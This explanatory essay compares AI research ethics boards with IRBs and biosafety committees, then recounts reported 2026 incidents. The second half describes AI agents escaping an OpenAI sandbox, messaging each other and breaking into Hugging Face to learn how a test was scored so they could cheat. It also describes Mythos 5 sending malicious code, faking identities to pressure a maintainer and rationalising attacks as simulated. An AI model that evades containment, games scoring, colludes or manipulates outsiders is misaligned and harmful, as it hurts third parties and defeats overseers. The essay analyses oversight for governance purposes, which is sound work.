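Bernstein and colleagues had no comparison group, and a few researchers had applied for the grants partly because of the review, so the results may overstate its benefits. The study also measured researchers' opinions, not effects on people outside the university. In the survey, 73 percent agreed that the review made public criticism of their project less likely, which benefits Stanford whether or not the projects became safer.

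At least one panelist would have liked to veto several projects, but the panel could only recommend rejection because the funding program kept the final decision. Most of the researchers surveyed thought the panel should be able to reject a proposal, but some engineers feared that it would block research on important questions because of harms that might never happen.

In *Response to NSF's Request for Information on Research Ethics*, Waeiss, Huang and colleagues drew on five years of experience with the review to urge the National Science Foundation to promote similar reflection in its own grants. The process has changed since 2020, and Stanford HAI (2024), which awards the grants under review, acknowledges that it brought administrative problems.

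Companies do not fund their own staff through grants, so they cannot withhold grants until a project passes ethics review. Bernstein and colleagues suggest making permission to hire conditional on the review instead. At an AI developer, it might work better to make access to computing power conditional on it, since nobody can train a large model without computing power. Avoiding the review would also be harder than at Stanford, where researchers can look for another funder, because employees cannot easily find another data center. However, the executives who allocate the chips usually want the model finished, and they would have to let a panel delay it.

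### Five choices and three designs

Anyone who sets up a board has to decide what it is responsible for, what legal standing it has, who sits on it, how it makes decisions and what resources it gets. Google, Axon and Stanford chose differently:

| | Google's council | Axon's board | Stanford's panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Hard questions about Google's AI | Ethics of policing technology | Harm to society from proposed research |
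| Standing | Outside advisers | Outside advisers | University panel attached to a funding program |
| Members | Eight outsiders | Twelve outsiders | Professors from many departments |
| Decisions | Advice | Advice, by majority vote | Recommendation, with the money withheld until the review ends |
| Resources | Four planned meetings | Help from a law school's Policing Project | Professors' time |

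None of the three had a legal right to stop anything. A company could grant a board that right by contract, but if the company broke the contract, a court would usually award compensation instead of forcing it to obey. Shares give a board firmer power. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, has a Long-Term Benefit Trust with a special class of shares that lets it elect some of the company's directors. This gives the trust influence over who runs Anthropic, but not a vote on particular experiments.

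Jordan (2019) proposed in *Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee* that Congress authorize a public system modeled on the biosafety committees that review recombinant DNA work. Each institution would have a committee of at least seven people, including AI experts and an outsider. The committee would sort projects into four risk groups, as biologists sort microbes. Group 1 includes software that adjusts a game to the player, group 2 includes autocorrect, which might weaken people's grammar, and group 4 includes a superintelligent system that can copy itself. The local committee would send the riskiest projects to a federal committee.

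The biological comparison is useful for deciding who should review what, but it works less well for the risk groups. Biologists usually know which disease a microbe causes before they order a sample, whereas an AI developer may not know what a model can do until it has trained and tested it. None of Jordan's examples in the four groups resembles a model that can break into computers, although she would send research with military uses to the federal committee.

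In *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues proposed a narrower kind of review board that a company could set up itself. This catastrophic-risk review board would decide, or advise on, whether the company should publish a finding or share a model. It would include at least one person from each of the company's technical safety, governance and security teams. Researchers would fill in a questionnaire about how others could misuse their work and whether it would speed up competitors. The board could skip harmless papers, and might fully review only three to ten decisions a year.

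Wasil and colleagues also proposed a way to reduce the incentive to publish. A team with a dangerous finding would write it up, have the paper time-stamped and lock it in an encrypted archive. If another team published the same result, the first could release its paper to prove that it had made the discovery earlier. Robert Hooke did something similar in the seventeenth century when he published his law of springs as an anagram. The archive would keep the finding from outsiders, at least for a while, but the team's company could still use it to build a more dangerous model.

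A different kind of proposal covers experiments on AI systems that might matter morally. Reviewers would ask whether a test was likely to distress the system and whether the researchers needed to deceive it. Consent would be especially difficult, because a system hiding bad intentions could refuse the tests that might expose them.

### What company committees already do

Several large technology companies run internal ethics committees for AI research. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Looking before we leap* (2022) drew on workshops with 42 people from public and private AI institutions and interviews with eight experts. It found that company committees tended to have more money and staff than university ones, and to consider effects on society as well as on research subjects. Some could only recommend changes, while others could halt a project.

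One company's committee followed projects over time, and might talk to a team during data collection, before publication, and afterwards to see whether the feared harm had occurred. The Ada Lovelace Institute did not know whether other companies did the same. It recommended that committees review high-risk projects at several stages.

None of the company committees in the study had an outside member. Some consulted outsiders, and one company said it had spoken to more than 25 experts about a biomedical project. But companies often required these experts to sign confidentiality agreements, which can last forever and carry heavy penalties. An academic supported by a university's lawyers might accept terms that a small charity would refuse. Signing may also prevent an expert from telling anyone that the company ignored her, and being able to tell people this was the main power Axon's board had.

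### An approved study of a dangerous skill

Suppose an AI company runs a dangerous-capability test to find out whether its model could help an amateur make a dangerous virus. It recruits a hundred people with no laboratory training and gives them harmless microbes and tasks that require some of the skills needed to make such a virus. Half can use the model and the internet, and the other half can use only the internet.

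Because the test involves human participants, the company could ask an IRB to review it, and would have to if a federal agency were funding it. The board would check that the volunteers understood the purpose, that they had learned to use the equipment safely, and that the company would protect their privacy. A biosafety committee might check the microbes.

If the volunteers with the model did twice as well as the others, the company would have learned something alarming about its product. Nobody in the study would have been harmed, and the IRB would have done its job. But the IRB would not have asked whether the company should release the model or who should see the results, because those questions are outside its remit. The company could truthfully say in the published study that an ethics board had approved the research, and many readers would assume that the board had considered the danger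 to the public.

Unlike an institutional review board, a board for AI research would have to ask how the model could affect people outside the study, and what the company would do if those effects could be harmful.

### Whether review would work in an AI company

Nobody can yet write a precise rule that separates dangerous AI experiments from safe ones. This is probably the best argument for a board, which can judge projects that no legislator foresaw. A board would also require staff to describe the risks in writing before they had spent months on the work. Several of the Stanford researchers found this useful even when the panel asked for nothing more.

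The first difficulty in reviewing AI research is deciding what to submit. Carpenter (2024) examines proposals to regulate AI as the FDA regulates drugs, by requiring experiments and giving the government a veto over a company's research and development. This works for drugs partly because the product is well defined and the regulator can observe what the company does. The pill tested in a trial is the one the company later sells, whereas an AI company may retrain a model many times, combine it with other software and offer it for thousands of purposes. No single protocol covers all of these changes and uses.

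A board could review specific decisions at AI companies, such as whether to approve a large training run, let employees use the new model, or release it to customers. The companies' own safety frameworks already require checks at some of these points. Everyday work between them would go unreviewed, just as an IRB does not watch every blood test.

Unexpected results are harder to deal with, because a board may approve a plan whose outcome nobody can predict. Bernstein and colleagues concede that their panel will miss some harms. When a model turns out to have a dangerous skill, an AI company could follow the federal pathogen policy's rule of stopping and reporting within 24 hours. But the company would have to be testing for that skill, and the board would have to meet within days.

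Companies worry that review will delay them. Some people who had designed review procedures for industry told the Ada Lovelace Institute that the traditional model was too slow for product development. But commercial IRBs work quickly, and Wasil and colleagues suggest a limit of around two weeks for publication decisions. A two-week delay matters little in a project that takes months, unless a competitor is about to release something similar. In that case, every company would prefer a rule that also delayed its rivals, which a voluntary board cannot impose.

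Expertise is a more serious problem, because many of the people who best understand the newest models work for the companies that make them. University committees, whose members are often unpaid volunteers, frequently lack the training to review AI research, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute. Some questions don't require technical knowledge, such as whether schools should have armed drones, which Axon's board doubted. But to judge whether a model can write effective malware, a board would need paid specialists and its own access to the model. Otherwise it would depend on the company's summary, as Penn's board depended on the gene-therapy researchers.

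Secrecy is a weaker objection to review boards than companies suggest. Jordan points out that drug companies list their trials on public registries without giving up their trade secrets. The risk of leaks also seems small. Wasil and colleagues assume that each person who knows a secret has a 99.5 percent chance of keeping it. A secret known to 500 employees then has a 91.8 percent chance of leaking, and adding seven reviewers raises this to 92.1 percent. For a secret known to only 100 people, the reviewers raise the chance from about 39 to 42 percent. These figures treat reviewers as no less discreet than employees, but a company that has already told hundreds of its staff has little reason to object to telling seven reviewers.

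The hardest problem is keeping a board independent of the company. Wasil and colleagues acknowledge that an employee on the board may fear retaliation if she opposes a release that company leaders are excited about. Outsiders have less to fear, but a company can replace them, as Axon did when it replaced its critical board with a council led by an executive. Chinese law requires company committees to include outsiders, but the company appoints them. In a better arrangement, someone else would choose the members, and their pay would come from a fund that the company could not cut off. Few companies will volunteer for that, because it would give the board real power over them.

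A weak board could be worse than none if it makes the public think somebody is in control. Bernstein and colleagues worry about "ethicswashing," in which a company or university uses a review with no real power to look responsible. Max Isaacs, a lawyer who worked with Axon's board, told The Markup that relying on companies to create such boards was "a very problematic concept." Ryan Calo, one of the members who resigned, values ethical advice but thinks "law needs to be a backstop."

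Axon's board avoided this problem by publishing reports and by resigning publicly when the company bypassed it. A company could write similar rights into a board's rules, including the right to publish a dissent and to announce how many projects it had opposed. A medical researcher in the Stanford study said that an IRB that passed too many harmful experiments would be "in real trouble," but that the Stanford panel would face no such consequences, so it was unclear how much authority the panel should have. The FDA can disqualify an IRB that breaks the rules, but only the company can dismiss its own AI board, and it may be happy with a board that keeps approving dangerous work.

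## AI security tests that reached outsiders in 2026

In July 2026, AI models attacked people and companies that had no part in the tests the models were taking. OpenAI, a private company, and the AI Security Institute (AISI), part of a British government department, were running dangerous-capability tests to find out how well the models could hack. In their main public accounts, neither organization mentions approval by an independent committee.

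These accidents happened during research, and the first mainly involved a model that OpenAI never planned to sell. An AI ethics board that reviewed only products would not have reviewed that model.

### How OpenAI's test reached Hugging Face

OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model must write a working attack on a known software flaw. OpenAI says in its technical report that it runs such tests to decide what safeguards a model needs before release. It gave the tasks to tens of thousands of agents, copies of a model that work alone over many steps and can use software tools. Most of the trouble came from an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be unusually persistent.

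To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block hacking. It relied mainly on a sandbox, a computing environment with no direct access to the internet, to contain them. The agents got out and, between July 11 and 13, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been exchanging messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored, so that they could cheat.

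The agents took passwords and other credentials, some internal data and four private collections of code from Hugging Face. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no sign of tampering with the company's public models. The agents also broke into software that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, had left exposed. OpenAI (2026) reported that the agents used four accounts on other services during the attack.

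OpenAI had several warnings. In late May one of its teams saw agents in other work leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and staff traced the activity to ExploitGym, but the people on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. On July 5, after an internal service crashed, staff discovered that agents had taken control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, made repairs and restarted its hacking tests on July 7, but agents were on the internet again the next day.

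Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI did not know at the time that its agents were attacking Hugging Face. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on July 16. OpenAI connected the intrusion to its agents on July 20, and five days later it stopped all training and use of the research model. The company concedes that it could have responded faster to some early signals.

OpenAI says that two committees reviewed its repairs after the attack, but it does not say whether either had considered the test beforehand or who approved the restart on July 7. The decision to restart matters more, because by then the company knew that agents had seized one of its own systems.

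### A public tester makes a similar mistake

AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models to compare a new simulated computer network with an existing one. The models had to retrieve a protected piece of data from the network. AISI also switched off the hacking filters. Unlike OpenAI, it deliberately gave the agents internet access, because a human attacker would have it and the agents needed to download tools.

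According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took action against real people or organizations in ten of the runs. Nine of those runs involved Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the worst one, the model submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer, who decides which changes to accept. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm but admits that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

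The attacks began on July 25. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on July 28 and shut down the tests within an hour. The team was relying on general monitoring because AISI had not built real-time monitoring for this kind of test.

When models were weaker, AISI judged the risk of giving them internet access acceptable, and it concedes that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough." AISI does not say in its report who made the judgment or whether anyone outside the testing team had checked it.

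AISI had not thought it necessary to tell the models to leave outsiders alone. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, later tested how much difference a warning would have made. They simulated the incident and added evidence to the model's progress notes that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Mythos 5 still attacked in every trial, even with 16 such additions, though it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person when the researchers asked it directly. When they also added an instruction not to attack, it attacked in only 3 of 25 trials.

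An instruction would therefore have been an easy and useful precaution, but one that fails 12 percent of the time is not reliable. A reviewer who only questioned the model before the test would have been falsely reassured. Newer models may be even harder to judge. Opus 5.5, a later Anthropic model, did not attack in these trials, but that may be partly because it more often recognized that it was being tested.

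AISI had no product to sell, so commercial pressure alone cannot explain what went wrong. But Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models and depends on their goodwill. This gives AISI some reason to accept the industry's usual practices.

Those practices had failed elsewhere too. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which its Claude models broke into real systems. An outside partner had built the tests and told the models they had no internet access, but had connected them to the internet by mistake. One break-in happened in January, and Anthropic did not find it until August. Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that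 the incidents had different causes but a common failure: "You just don't test without monitoring."

### Investigators who needed an invitation

OpenAI investigated its own accident with help from the security company CrowdStrike. It also invited METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Three of their researchers spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 complete records of what agents had done and how they had reasoned.

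OpenAI chose the dates the three researchers could examine, and it could remove non-public information from their report. In a post with the same title as the report, one of the three, Greenblatt (2026), lists what the agreement left out. The researchers did not assess whether OpenAI's safeguards had been effective, how far the break-in had gone, or whether OpenAI's own investigation was sound. A review board would want to know all of this before letting the tests resume.

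METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. It also worried that if its report was too harsh, other companies might not invite outsiders after their own accidents. METR acknowledges that this affected some of its decisions about wording and redactions, but it stands by its conclusions. Commercial IRBs face a similar problem with their clients.

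Britain's AISI investigated itself while Anthropic separately analyzed its model's behavior, and the two shared their findings. AISI agreed to give METR the records for an independent review. The Decoder reported that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents routinely and have independent researchers investigate the worst, or at least check the company's findings.

No AI regulator had the kind of authority over OpenAI that federal officials used to suspend research at Johns Hopkins in 2001.

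### What a review beforehand would have asked

Even without the Common Rule's funding limit, an IRB would not have had jurisdiction over either test, because neither tester set out to study people. The rule counts people as subjects if a researcher obtains information about them by interacting with them. The software maintainer came close to that description once Mythos 5 began sending messages and AISI began studying the exchange. But nobody had planned to involve the maintainer, so a board reading the protocol would have found no human subjects in it.

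A committee modeled on the biosafety committees for genetically modified organisms would have started with the danger to outsiders. It would have asked what the models could do if they got out, and whether the containment was strong enough for that. It would probably have put these questions to both testers:

| Question | OpenAI | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Can the models reach the internet? | Not directly | Yes, deliberately |
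| Will the hacking filters be on? | No | No |
| Can the models solve every task as intended? | No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 | Faulty instructions in some runs implied that they could not |
| Who will be watching? | Security staff, through general alerts | Security staff, through general alerts |

The question about impossible tasks may have been the most useful one. According to OpenAI, 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages came from the 198 that no model had solved. An agent that could not succeed honestly kept looking for another way. AISI also thinks that near-impossible tasks push models toward breaking the rules, though some of its agents did so even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

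AISI would probably have gained more than OpenAI from a review before testing began. A reviewer could have seen from its plan that powerful models would have open internet access with no one watching closely. Biosafety approvals cover a particular organism. Under a similar rule for AI models, permission to test an older model would not have carried over to Mythos 5, and AISI would have had to reconsider the risk.

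Even so, reviewers from the same field might have approved the test. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which also tests AI models, told Scientific American that AISI's experiment was "good science and reasonable practice," although he thought it should have had purpose-built monitoring from the start.

A committee would probably have accepted OpenAI's plan, because the sandbox would have looked safe and the agents escaped through a flaw that nobody knew about. Its best opportunity to intervene would have come between July 5 and July 7, before the test restarted. A committee with the power to halt work after a surprise, as the federal pathogen policy requires, could have refused the restart until somebody explained what the agents had been doing, even if it had not predicted the attack on Hugging Face.

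AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests after its own accident, according to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It resumed most testing about two months later, once it had restricted internet access, added live monitoring and changed how it designed the tests.

### How AI companies review themselves

OpenAI and Anthropic both have safety frameworks, voluntary policies on what dangerous abilities to test for and what safeguards each ability requires. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of employees assesses the most advanced models and advises the company's leaders, who decide. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees this work. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the board can reverse the leaders' decision.

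Anthropic had a similar arrangement under the 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model's safeguards were good enough for release. They had to share the decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead, but did not need the trust's consent.

Both companies publish their frameworks and usually release test results with a new model. They do not routinely publish how often their reviewers objected or how often executives overruled them, so outsiders cannot tell how strictly the companies apply their own rules.

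The frameworks have concentrated on whether a model is safe to release, so companies can easily neglect a prototype they will never release. OpenAI now plans to check models for misbehavior throughout their development, including those it uses only internally. In June the test kept running because nobody had shown that it needed to stop. OpenAI's staff should now pause work after a serious alarm unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is false.

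OpenAI adds that its current monitoring, which uses AI to check agents' reasoning and actions, would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. The company made this estimate with hindsight. Such monitoring will also fail to raise an alarm if it accepts an agent's bad justification for an attack. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often justified its attacks by reasoning, on poor evidence, that the targets were simulated.

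### When internal review stops work

A company's internal review can stop a release. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorized tasks (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). Much the same faults had caused the July accidents.

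Giving up a finished model is expensive, so this decision is good evidence that OpenAI's safety staff have influence. But it stopped a release rather than an experiment, because OpenAI had already built the model and run the tests that exposed its faults. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

Anthropic went further and delayed the research itself. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 30, 2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would wait at least six more weeks before training its next model so that it could improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. It has paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

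The delay may have little effect on safety because smaller-scale research continues in the meantime. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Their estimate depends on a model of how AI progress works, but it is a reason not to count six weeks without training as six weeks of extra safety.

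Both companies could also reverse these decisions at any time. The public hears about projects that executives agreed to hold back, but not about those they approved over safety staff's objections. Two well-publicized holds are evidence that internal review can work, but they are little help in estimating how often it does.

### The lawsuit and the government's early access

California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over the attack on Hugging Face, alleging that it was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). A private laboratory can be sued regardless of who funds it or whether it planned to release the model. The alarms in June and early July will probably matter a great deal to the case, because it is hard to argue that an accident was unforeseeable when a similar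 one happened the week before.

The threat of lawsuits could encourage companies to set up proper reviews, because a company that never considered the risk looks careless in court. It could also discourage reviewers from writing down their worries, since opposing lawyers might later read them to a jury. Which effect is stronger may depend on how courts treat companies that can show they took a written warning seriously.

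The federal government has concentrated on the period just before models are released. An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework giving officials access to top models up to 30 days before release. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that by early August the White House had completed a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking ability.

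In practice, companies may have little choice. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that this amounts to licensing. The government can evidently stop a release, but no release was planned for the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

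### Three proposals in Congress

By December 4, 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compares them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of AI models and let the government block dangerous ones, without overriding stronger state laws.

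Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a company to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The FDA has a similar power over new drugs, but it also controls the trials that come before approval. The bill's approval requirement would not have applied to OpenAI's unreleased prototype.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would not set any binding federal safety standards. Its evaluations could reveal that a model was dangerous, but a company would not need permission to run a particular experiment.

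The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, comes closest to providing for research review. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they might have seen the June alarm and questioned the July restart. The government could also require limits on how fast models' capabilities grow. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, a description that fits the attack on Hugging Face almost exactly.

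Even the SAFE AI Act, as Transformer describes it, does not clearly require anyone's approval before a dangerous test begins. Most of its measures would not start for 18 months. It would also be an American law, so a British government laboratory could keep setting its own rules.
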